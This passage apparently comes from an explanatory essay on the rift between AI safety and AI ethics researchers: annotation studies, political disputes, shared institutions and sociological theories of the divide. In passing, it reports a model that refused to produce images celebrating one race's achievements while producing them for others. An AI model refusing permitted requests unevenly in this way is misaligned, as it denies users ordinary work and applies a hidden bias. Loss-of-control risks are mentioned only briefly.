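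Two people independently rated 91% of the papers. Birhane and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of papers on which the two agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both had labelled 52% of papers concrete at random, they would have agreed on 0.52² + 0.48², or 50%, of them. The actual kappa for concreteness was 0.93, which means they agreed on about 96% of papers. The values for disparity and explicitness were 0.91 and 0.92.

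This excellent agreement shows that the annotators applied the scheme consistently, not that "agnostic" papers are shallow. A careful paper on whether a machine can be morally responsible would count as agnostic if it never mentioned unequal harm. Half of the AIES papers were agnostic, compared with a quarter of the FAccT papers, and some of that gap may reflect different subjects. Birhane and colleagues also admired a paper on China's social credit system that they couldn't fit into their scheme.

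The "inadequate" rating depends even more on the annotators' own views. One paper in this category predicted who was likely to be arrested again in Los Angeles, so that the city could offer those people social services. Birhane and colleagues thought it needed more discussion of racism in the justice system. Someone who cared mainly about getting help to people might have rated it highly. Two annotators with similar politics could agree almost perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't show that their ratings were right.

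The political complaint is clearer in their closer reading of papers on COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Many of these papers addressed how to make the predictions fairer, but not why the police arrest so many Black people or whether better predictions would help preserve a harmful system.

### Domingos and the quarrel over ethics review

Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, objected to fairness research for almost the opposite reason. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring most papers to discuss their effects on society, and its organisers warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. In his Spectator article *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), Domingos said this politicised the field. He accepted that data can be biased, but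 argued that a learning algorithm is just a formula and can no more be racist than y = ax + b. In his view, "debiasing" an algorithm therefore meant adding a bias in favour of particular groups.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, replied to Domingos that if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police make 10 arrests per 1,000 people in one and 20 in the other. Applying the same formula, 2x + 5, to both arrest rates gives risk scores of 25 and 45. Gelman agreed that attempts to remove bias can make things worse, but thought Domingos was too confident that existing algorithms had none.

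Domingos also wrote, in Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021), that opponents had called him a racist and a misogynist, that his department had distanced itself from him, and that one opponent had published a list of people who had liked or shared his posts. By his account, she later apologised, and he suffered no formal professional consequences. Dozens of computer science academics signed a letter against what they saw as the repression of scientific debate.

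This is one participant's account of one quarrel, so it can't show how ethics researchers usually treat their critics. Domingos wrote that several of the ringleaders were AI ethicists, but his main opponent directed machine learning research at a technology company, so the dispute was partly within mainstream machine learning.

In *Atomist or Holist?*, Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2023) offer a less partisan explanation of the fight over ethics statements. "Atomists" think scientists should establish facts and leave values to others, while "holists" think values already influence research and that scientists have a duty to society. Taken to extremes, the first view leads to technocracy and the second to dogmatism. One of the three writers is mostly an atomist, one is mostly a holist and one is in between. They base these categories on philosophy and history, so it is unknown how many researchers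 fit either one.

Some EA and safety writers also attribute ethics researchers' hostility to politics. They argue that AI ethics attracts people from the social justice left, who see a movement with billionaire donors as a threat. Others in EA reply that ethics researchers are angry about real harms, and that safety researchers helped build up the companies responsible. Both explanations appear mostly in online comments, and neither side has tested them.

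### The campaign against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

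The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. Its definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, but also using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many ethics researchers use these concepts to explain why AI systems fail some groups.

The order cites three examples to support its case. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Vikings. Another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for other races. A third stated that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

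The historical images were wrong regardless of one's politics, and the unequal refusals were a form of racial bias that an ethics researcher could also measure. But these product faults don't show that any published study of bias is mistaken, and the order doesn't discuss any such study.

The order applies to federal purchases of language models, not to research or private sales, and allows exceptions for national security. It could still have a wider effect because the government is the technology industry's biggest customer (Axios, 2025). Neutrality is hard to define. Sahota, a technologist, asked NPR whether saying that measles vaccination is important now counts as political (Allyn, 2025). Companies can show that they meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's instructions or evaluations, which is transparency that many ethics researchers also want.

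### Too political or not political enough?

Domingos and Birhane both criticise efforts to debias algorithms, but they want opposite changes. Domingos thinks researchers who adjust predictions to equalise results between races are imposing their politics. Birhane and colleagues think such adjustments can leave an unjust institution in place while making it seem fixed. Each could be right about some papers, but FAccT can't follow both sets of advice. Criticism from both sides also doesn't show that the field has the balance right.

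Ethics researchers can reply that the field is too varied to be an echo chamber. Birhane and colleagues divide it into computational, philosophical and critical work, and companies employ many of its researchers. That is a good answer to the claim that everyone thinks alike, but a weaker one to the claim that the field leans left. Researchers can disagree fiercely about capitalism or mathematical fairness without any of them being conservative, and none of the FAccT respondents chose that label.

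A shared outlook doesn't make ethics researchers' findings wrong, any more than it makes safety researchers' warnings wrong. This is especially true when others can check the findings. Someone who distrusts Buolamwini and Gebru's politics can run photographs through the same kind of software and count the errors.

Politics can still affect which results researchers emphasise. The following invented example concerns software that predicts reoffending in two groups of 100 people.

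| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Others wrongly labelled high-risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to get one if they are in group A. Two auditors could agree on every number, yet one could call the software fair and the other biased. The argument over COMPAS involved a similar conflict. When groups reoffend at different rates, imperfect software generally can't give both equally reliable labels and equal error rates.

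Shared politics could also make it harder to publish an audit that finds no bias. The Pymetrics paper shows that FAccT can accept favourable results, but one paper can't rule out a general tendency to reject them. A better test would be to send reviewers two versions of the same audit with opposite results and compare their scores.

### How often ethics papers attack AI safety

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide more systematic evidence on hostility towards safety researchers. They used a language model to rate how papers in each field engage with the other, and found that 95.4% hardly engage at all. "Radical confrontation", in which a paper rejects the other field's approach, accounted for 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers, which implies about 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers.

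The difference is too large to be due to chance, so ethics papers do attack safety more often than safety papers attack ethics. But such attacks are rare, and about 21 ethics papers tried to connect the two fields' problems, nearly as many as attacked safety. A paper can also count as confrontational for making a reasoned argument, such as that talk of future catastrophe obscures present harm, so the label doesn't measure rudeness or political motives.

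These ratings are less certain than those of Birhane and colleagues. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, agreement (kappa) was initially 0.48 on how much a paper engaged with the other field and 0.38 on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. These rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings.

The comparison may also miss much of the hostility from the safety side. A safety researcher who thinks fairness work is trivial is more likely to write that in a forum comment than in a paper.

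## Workplaces where safety and ethics researchers work together

Some employers have both safety and ethics researchers, and a few projects deliberately recruit from both communities. Most of these workplaces keep the two kinds of work in separate teams, whose members collaborate on particular papers.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind already had a technical safety team when it opened a research unit on ethics and society in 2017. After it merged with Google's main AI team in 2023, the company had two oversight bodies. A Responsibility and Safety Council checked projects against the company's principles, and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg dealt with extreme risks from very capable systems.

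Safety and ethics researchers have written papers together. In 2021, the DeepMind researcher Laura Weidinger and 22 co-authors published a list of 21 risks from language models, sorted into six groups. The co-authors included Geoffrey Irving and Zac Kenton, who worked on technical safety, as well as Kasirzadeh and Birhane. Loss of control was not one of the six groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later used the same six groups, which safety researchers had helped to write, as their categories of ethics risk, and used a different set for safety.

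In April 2024, three years after firing Mitchell, Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building its models. This put many more ethics researchers in the same organisation as the safety team.

Anthropic also has separate teams for alignment and for societal impacts. The Verge counted nine people on the societal impacts team in late 2025, at a company of more than 2,000. One of the team's projects adapted constitutional AI, an alignment method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Team members and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the resulting principles. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well at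 language and mathematics. The paper appeared at FAccT in 2024 and combined a safety technique with public participation, which safety papers almost never use.

In March 2026, Anthropic moved its societal impacts team, its economists and the red team that tests models for dangerous abilities into a new Anthropic Institute. The alignment researchers did not join it. There is no public record of a quarrel between the alignment and societal impacts teams, but companies seldom publicise such disputes.

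### A government institute, two university centres and a partnership

In 2023, the British government planned for its AI Safety Institute to cover harms to society as well as dangerous capabilities. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

AISI dropped a subject that matters to ethics researchers, but it kept social scientists. Irving had joined from DeepMind, and Andrew Strait from the Ada Lovelace Institute. AISI and university researchers ran a study in which nearly 77,000 British people discussed politics with 19 language models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This result is useful both to safety researchers, who worry about mass manipulation, and to ethics researchers, who worry about misinformation.

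At Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence have shared staff and a research programme on AI. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the two centres, argued against splitting researchers into near-term and long-term camps, because early choices about AI affect what happens later. The university put both centres into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023. The Leverhulme Centre still isn't a safety centre, and one of its staff thought that only about a quarter of the people there worked on governing very advanced AI.

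The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, brings together organisations more than individual researchers. By 2024 it had 126 partners, including technology companies, universities and campaign groups. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it saw little sign that the partnership had changed how companies behaved.

Members of the Partnership on AI's new European committee still describe their aims differently. In statements the Partnership published, an OpenAI policy lead mentions safety, adoption and AI's benefits, while another member mentions exploitation, repression and inequity. Serving on the committee lets them hear each other's views but doesn't require them to produce anything together.

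### The International AI Safety Report

Safety and ethics researchers have to work together on the International AI Safety Report. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned it as a shared summary of the evidence on advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, chairs it. An interim edition was published in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 expert contributors, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 100.

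Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A government-nominated panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then review a combined draft. AISI and Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, provide administrative staff. Mila also contracts the writers, according to a podcast interview with two of them, Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper (StationLM's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026)). Casper said writers could reject comments from governments and companies. One prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph and failed to get it changed.

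Both communities took part in the 2025 edition. The writers included Mantas Mazeika, who works on AI safety, as well as Raji and Emma Strubell. The Stochastic Parrots paper had cited Strubell's estimates of AI's energy use. Russell and Hinton were senior advisers, as were Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

The project did not require contributors to agree on what matters most. Contributors to the 2025 edition said they still disagreed on major and minor questions, and Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* describes similar disputes over extreme risks in the interim edition. The project also makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for people with very different priorities to contribute. But someone still had to decide which risks to include, and the selection changed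 a good deal between the two full editions.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, including lead writers | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 24 |
| Sections on particular risks | 13 | 8 |
| Sections on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment | 4 | 0 |
| Sections on loss of control | 1 | 1 |

The 2026 edition also dropped sections on market concentration and on the gap in AI research between countries, and added one on human autonomy. In the 2025 edition, the six dropped sections filled about 38 of the 87 pages on particular risks, including about eight on bias.

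Bengio explained the change by saying that careful analysis was most valuable for "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high, and that he wanted to complement a new United Nations panel with a wider remit. The Carnegie Endowment had already criticised the project in 2024 for its narrow scope and limited set of stakeholders.

Only 13 of the 30 writers from 2025 wrote for the next edition, and Raji and Strubell were among those who didn't. But other people with a background in ethics joined or stayed. Kasirzadeh became a writer, as did Shalaleh Rismani of Mila, who studies the social harms of algorithms. The philosopher Carina Prunkl became one of the two lead writers. Nelson and Narayanan stayed on, and 23 of the 24 senior advisers had served in 2025. The project therefore still includes people from both communities, but the list of risks they write about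 is now closer to AI safety's.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven areas, including human rights, the environment and child safety as well as security, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Ethics subjects have thus moved to a different document.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call arrangements like this "compartmentalized coexistence". People share a venue or divide the labour, with one side handling fairness and the other alignment, and nobody asks how the parts affect each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that this can hold a coalition together, but warn that problems that span both areas get overlooked.

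Filtering training data is one such problem. A safety researcher may want to remove dangerous text before training a model, but a crude filter can also remove harmless writing by minorities, as the Stochastic Parrots paper warned. Someone who assesses a filter only for safety or only for bias could miss its other effect.

The contributor lists don't show who wrote which section, so outsiders can't tell how often safety and ethics researchers drafted text together. Some may only have commented on each other's work.

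### IASEAI: one conference, several tracks

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), founded in 2024 with Stuart Russell as president, tries to bring the two communities together in person. It held its first conference at the OECD in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. Speakers included Hinton, Ressa and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025). Crawford and Mitchell also took part, although Hinton had played down Mitchell's concerns on CNN less than two years earlier.

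The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry (Center for AI Policy, *IASEAI '25*, 2025). Its points included binding safety standards, international cooperation and more public money for research. Safety and ethics researchers could both support these without agreeing on which harms to prioritize.

The second conference, in February 2026, attracted more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. That is a large turnout for a new association, but it doesn't show whether safety and ethics researchers talked to each other.

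The conference's 2025 programme had separate tracks for global coordination, safety engineering, disinformation, interpretability and alignment. The tracks were divided by subject rather than between safety and ethics, but a specialist could still spend much of the conference among people with similar training. One 2026 panel, on human values and social norms, could also have been held at an ethics conference. It included talks on AI governance, democratic values and human rights (Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*).

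A workshop on social choice for AI ethics and safety, announced by Holliday (2025) in *Call for Submissions*, looks more likely to mix people. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Developers face this problem when they train a chatbot on human ratings. Suppose three raters rank three answers:

- Rater 1 prefers A to B, and B to C.
- Rater 2 prefers B to C, and C to A.
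- Rater 3 prefers C to A, and A to B.

Suppose three people compare a model's answers A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The usual training method gives each answer a single score, but no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the developer has to overrule at least one majority. A safety researcher would see a flaw in the model's objective, an ethics researcher would ask whose preferences lost, and they would need to address both concerns to solve the problem.

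Some of IASEAI's money comes from the safety side. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a grant of $1.85 million, and the institute's notice of July 2026 records another $1.95 million. Both grants were for general support, not a particular research topic. But the Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, and an ethics researcher who distrusts that campaign might stay away from IASEAI because of the funding. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has nevertheless become an affiliate.

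### Why these cases can't show what works

In these cases, a shared task seems the most likely cause of cooperation, because the joint products all came from people who had something specific to finish, such as a list of risks or a trained model. A shared employer isn't enough, as Google's treatment of its Ethical AI team showed. People also don't need to share a building, since the 33 writers of the 2026 safety report worked at nearly 30 institutions.

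Working close together can still help. The economist Christian Catalini studied laboratories on a Paris campus that had to move because of asbestos removal, and found that those that ended up together became 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. The building work largely determined who moved where, so this is good evidence that closeness itself made the difference. But those scientists, unlike safety and ethics researchers, weren't divided by a public quarrel.

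It is hard to tell whether a shared task helps safety and ethics researchers cooperate, partly because the institutions described here are already known for cooperation. Projects that gave both communities a shared task and then collapsed would have left few papers behind, so shared tasks might be just as common among failed projects.

A bigger problem is selection, because these workplaces may attract or hire people who already wanted to cooperate. Suppose that, wherever they work, 50% of researchers who want to cooperate eventually write a paper with someone from the other side, and 5% of other researchers do. If 80% of the staff at a mixed institute want to cooperate, compared with 20% elsewhere, then 41% of its staff will write such a paper, compared with 14% elsewhere. The institute's rate would be about three times as high even though working there had no effect on anyone.

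That example is invented, but the same people do work on several of these projects. Kasirzadeh worked on the DeepMind list, the 2026 safety report and the study of how to bridge the two fields. Prunkl, who helped to lead the safety report, criticised the split between near-term and long-term research in a 2020 paper with Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge. Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh both reviewed the safety report informally. These people were interested in both subjects before the project brought them together.

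Choosing willing people for a project is sensible, but the same arrangement might not work with unwilling ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint PhD programmes, shared red-teaming and common standards of peer review, without saying which would work best.

Google's 2024 reorganisation offers a somewhat better test because it moved whole teams at once. Researchers could compare how often members of those teams wrote with DeepMind's safety staff before and after the move, though people who disliked it may have left. A lottery for travel grants would be better still. If IASEAI had more qualified applicants than it could fund, it could choose among them at random, then count the joint papers written over the next few years by those who received grants and those who didn't. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who wrote with the other community would take about 200 people in each group.

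## Sociological explanations of the divide

AI safety and AI ethics attract somewhat different people, but that alone doesn't explain why they study different things or why some of their members attack each other. Sociologists and psychologists have described several ways a difference in membership could have these effects. People's tendency to mix with similar people and the ways of reasoning a community teaches mainly explain why research agendas drift apart, while hostility is 
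explained mainly by competition, group identity and boundary work (efforts to define who and what counts as legitimate in a field).

### Contacts among similar people

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) divides homophily into two parts. Baseline homophily comes from who is available. In a department that is 90% men, a man will have mostly male colleagues even if he chooses them at random. Inbreeding homophily is any similarity beyond that, which can come from personal preference or from clubs and workplaces that bring similar people together.

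In AI research, a field's founders may recruit people they know, who tend to resemble them. News of jobs, grants and promising problems may travel through the same contacts, so a student would mostly hear about problems that similar people already study. Ties between dissimilar people also break more often, so a friendship between a safety engineer and a sociologist of policing may be less likely to last than one between two safety engineers. After some years, the fields could have different agendas even though neither has rejected the other's.

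This explanation predicts that the two sides will mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. This is only weak support, because most papers in any specialty don't refer to most other specialties.

The explanation also works better for training than for gender. In the research that McPherson and colleagues reviewed, race divided people's networks most strongly, followed roughly by age, religion, education, occupation and gender. Gender is the best-documented demographic difference between safety and ethics, but it comes last in that ranking. The ranking mostly describes Americans' personal lives, so researchers' networks may differ. Nobody has checked whether researchers who write papers together across the two fields resemble each other in training more than chance would predict.

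### Epistemic cultures

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the concept of epistemic cultures in a 1999 book that compared particle physics with molecular biology. An epistemic culture is the set of habits and arrangements through which a field decides what it knows. The physicists she studied worked in huge teams and put much of their effort into understanding the errors of their detectors. The biologists worked in small laboratories, and when an experiment failed, they usually varied the procedure and tried again.

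Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, apply the idea to people drawn together by EA, existential risk and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now. They argue that these people form one community with shared values and methods, sustained by four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research, and prize competitions.

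Their opening example shows how recruitment into such a culture could shape what people research. A computer science student who worries about AI joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*. Discussions on online forums about doing the most good persuade her to work on AI risk. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. By then she has learned which problems matter and what kind of argument counts as good, though a student who began in a sociology department would have learned different standards.

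Money helped build this community but doesn't fully explain why it lasts. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave it a lot of money, then closed when his company went bankrupt. The community carried on, though it still had other rich donors.

Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics in the same depth, so their work can't show that safety is the more closed field. Their work appeared in a special issue critical of the AI industry. Émile Torres, who coined the TESCREAL label, also contributed to the issue, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. But people closer to AI safety describe the field in similar terms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

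If epistemic cultures cause the divide, researchers should disagree about evidence even when they agree about which dangers are serious. Bo and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern when they asked researchers to rate four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. Ratings of severity hardly differed between disciplines, but opinions on method differed more. For serious present-day risks, sociotechnical researchers rated studies with human participants 0.74 points more useful than other methods, while technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points more useful.

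This is the strongest evidence for any of the five mechanisms, but it compares technical with sociotechnical researchers rather than safety with ethics researchers. The sample also probably overrepresents people comfortable with both fields.

In one of their interviews, a woman in a very theoretical research group said she worried that colleagues would think she was doing "woman" research if she ran studies with people. If others feel the same, women in technical groups may avoid a method the field needs, and the method may keep its low status.

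### Competition for money and attention

According to realistic group conflict theory, groups become hostile when they want something that only one of them can have. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif tested this at boys' holiday camps. He let boys make friends, then put the friends in opposing teams and held contests that only one team could win, and the friendships collapsed. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) summarises this work and adds that competition strengthens loyalty within each group, while goals that require both groups encourage cooperation.

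Safety and ethics researchers with different backgrounds want money for different projects. If they apply to the same foundation, or want the same minister's attention, one side's success leaves less for the other. Each side then has a reason to persuade outsiders that the other's work is a waste. Loyalty to their own side may also make people less willing to correct its exaggerations.

The theory predicts less hostility when both sides have more money. Philanthropists have recently promised large sums to both, so hostility should be falling, but nobody has measured it from year to year. The openly confrontational papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found are too few to show a trend.

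Those papers do show that ethics researchers attack safety more often than the reverse. Resentment over safety's larger share of philanthropic money could explain this. But criticizing powerful institutions is also a normal part of ethics research, so the pattern could appear without any rivalry over grants.

Inequality doesn't always produce resentment. Tajfel and Turner point out that disadvantaged groups have often admired richer groups and looked down on themselves. Antagonism tended to grow when these groups stopped accepting their lower status, sometimes while their material position was improving.

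*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on how to evaluate AI, treats money and competition as partial causes of the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that funding, lobbying and differences between the communities may be the main causes of open confrontation, but they did not test this. One test would be to compare researchers who apply to the same funders with researchers who don't.

### Group identity

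Tajfel and Turner thought competition for resources was an incomplete explanation, because people favour their own group even when there is nothing to compete for. In the experiments behind their theory, researchers divided people into two groups on a trivial basis, or openly at random. Participants then shared money between anonymous members of the groups, but never gave any to themselves. The figures below illustrate the kind of choice they faced.

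| Choice | Member of own group gets | Member of other group gets |
|---|---|---|
| Biggest lead | 7 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 13 | 13 |
| Most money for own group | 19 | 25 |

Someone who only wanted their group to do well would choose the last row. Participants cared about fairness, but they also cared more about beating the other group than about getting the most money for their own. Tajfel and Turner argue that this is because people take part of their self-esteem from their groups, so they want those groups to compare well with others.

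A new safety researcher might start to want AI safety to look good. AI ethics is an obvious field to compare it with, because both aim to protect people from AI. The safety researcher might emphasise technical rigour, while an ethics researcher might emphasise concern for people AI has already harmed. Differences in gender, politics or training make the groups easier to recognise, so criticism of a method can feel like criticism of a type of person.

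However, the experiments also suggest that this can happen without demographic differences. The randomly assigned groups had none, and their members still favoured their own group.

Identity theory predicts hostility even where the two sides want the same policies. The dispute over the 2023 pause letter fits that prediction, because Gebru and her co-authors condemned the letter while agreeing with some of its recommendations. But they gave reasons for condemning it, so their partial agreement doesn't show that the rest of the dispute was about identity.

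Funding could provide a better test, because the identity and competition explanations predict different reactions to it. Suppose ethics funding doubles while safety funding quadruples. If ethics researchers mainly want enough money for their work, they should become less hostile. If they mainly care about how their field compares with safety, they could become more hostile, because they have fallen further behind. Testing this would require repeated surveys of how each side feels about the other, which don't exist.

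Identity also matters only to people who identify with a group. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, 77 of whom identified with more than one research area. Researchers like these may have little interest in defending one field against another.

### Who gets to define safety

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists persuade the public that they deserve authority and money. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a physicist in Victorian Britain. Tyndall described science as useful and based on observed facts when he was arguing against the Church's authority over nature, but as abstract and theoretical when he wanted scientists to have more prestige than engineers.

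According to Gieryn, members of a profession do boundary work when they want to expand into an area that others claim, keep rivals out of their own area, or protect themselves from outside control. He mostly wrote about the boundary between science and everything else, but thought that specialties within science probably used the same tactics.

People in AI with different training have different ideas of good work. When a government or funder needs experts, each side can define the subject so that only its own members qualify. The side whose definition is accepted gets the jobs and grants, and students then learn the kind of work that definition covers.

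Both sides do this in the dispute over the word "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many safety researchers reserve the word for catastrophes from future systems. This keeps fairness research outside the field, so someone who audits police software might not qualify for a safety grant. Some people on the safety side also dismiss ethics research as "non-technical".

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes ethics researchers' objection that biased police software is a safety problem for the people it harms. In Gieryn's terms, this is an attempt at expansion, because it would give fairness researchers a claim to money and positions set aside for safety. Some ethics researchers also try to exclude their rivals by calling fear of extinction pseudo-religious, much as Tyndall tried to strengthen his own field's authority by contrasting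 it with religion.

The two sides similarly disagree about what "existential" means. When Hinton played down Gebru's and Mitchell's concerns on CNN, he used the word to mean a threat to humanity as a whole. Bristow and colleagues note that ethics researchers also use it for threats to particular people or communities. By that definition, a wrongful arrest could be an existential harm to the person arrested.

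Boundary work can be sincere. Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical. Similarly, there are good reasons both to study extinction risk separately and to count a wrongful arrest as a safety failure.

Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that the same people will change their definitions to suit the audience. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see a gap between the definition researchers would accept and the one they use. That fits the prediction loosely, but it doesn't show that researchers switch definitions when money or authority is at stake. To show that, someone would have to compare how the same organisations use "safety" in grant applications, technical papers and testimony to governments.

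### Real disagreement

A rival explanation is that the two sides disagree about AI, and that who they are is secondary. People who expect AI to escape human control join AI safety, while those more concerned about its present effects join AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues think the likelihood of uncontrollable AI may be one of the root disagreements. They also describe safety researchers' priorities as mainly utilitarian, because these researchers try to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. Ethics researchers give more weight to equality and to people who are already badly off.

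A simple calculation shows how much the likelihood matters. Suppose a researcher can either audit medical software, which would save ten lives, or do safety research that would reduce the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by one part in 100,000. If that chance is 5%, the safety research saves an average of

8,000,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.00001 = 4,000 lives.

If the chance is 0.001%, the average is 0.8 lives, so the audit is better. Two people with the same background and values could therefore choose different fields.

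People who agree on the 5% can still choose differently. If the ten patients belong to a group that doctors have long neglected, someone who gives priority to disadvantaged people might choose the audit. Someone with strict standards of evidence might refuse to rely on the one-in-100,000 figure, because nobody can measure it.

Roytburg and Miller also trace the separation to disagreements about risk, evidence and moral priorities. They add that engineers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for a developer to know what to change in a model.

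People feared losing control of AI long before the AI safety community existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* discusses a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines could come to dominate people. EA's membership can't have produced that idea, though it may help explain why the idea has since attracted so much money.

The subjects of confrontational papers also suggest that some of the hostility is about substance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 12 of the 32 confrontational papers (37.5%) discussed how to train AI systems on human preferences, compared with about 10% of papers that hardly engaged with the other field. Some of the confrontational papers questioned whether developers can combine people's conflicting values into a single target, which people could disagree about whatever their gender or training. However, the sample is small, and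 language models did much of the sorting.

Bo and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because researchers in different disciplines mostly agreed about how severe the risks were. However, the sample may be missing people who disagree more strongly.

Real disagreement doesn't rule out the other explanations, because a person's background can affect their values and their estimates of risk. Bristow and colleagues accept that differences in background and privilege may partly explain the two sides' moral priorities. To find out whether people disagree before they join a field or only afterwards, researchers could survey students before they join either field and again a few years later. If the students already disagree in the first survey, their beliefs probably helped them choose a field. If the gap appears only in the later survey, they probably learned to disagree in their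 fields.

### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues think all these explanations start from too simple a picture. They describe the two camps as stereotypes, because the groups overlap, members of each disagree with one another, and many people fit neither. Researchers also disagree about whether open models are dangerous, whether intelligence is measurable, and whether AI companies have too much power. Ten yes-or-no questions like these would allow 1,024 combinations of answers, and the two stereotypes would cover only two of them.

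Answers to such questions tend to go together, so the real number of common positions is much smaller. The co-authorship network also shows that safety and ethics are fairly separate fields. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's figures support Bristow and colleagues' main point, because most researchers in either field take no part in the dispute.

Bristow and colleagues worry that the stereotypes could become accurate if people start to act on them. When everyone's opinions line up with a single division, fewer people have something in common with both sides, and each side finds it easier to caricature the other. They offer five pieces of advice:

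- Build institutions in which different teams have responsibility for different concerns.
- Bring people from many backgrounds into joint projects, such as letters calling for legal protection for independent AI testers.
- Test disputed claims where possible, as Hoes and Gilardi did with the distraction claim.
- Speak up when the other side is right or one's own side is wrong.
- Where appropriate, give the public a say in decisions about AI.

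They give examples of each but no evidence that any of them reduces conflict. Separate teams could even lead to the compartmentalized coexistence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about. Bristow and colleagues also withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check some of the reported complaints.

The advice to speak up for the other side is the most directly aimed at group identity. An ethics researcher who praises a safety paper is hard to dismiss as a partisan of AI safety. But Tajfel and Turner note that the more intense a conflict becomes, the more people treat members of their own group who side with the other as traitors. Following this advice may be particularly risky for early-career researchers, who depend on senior colleagues for jobs and references.
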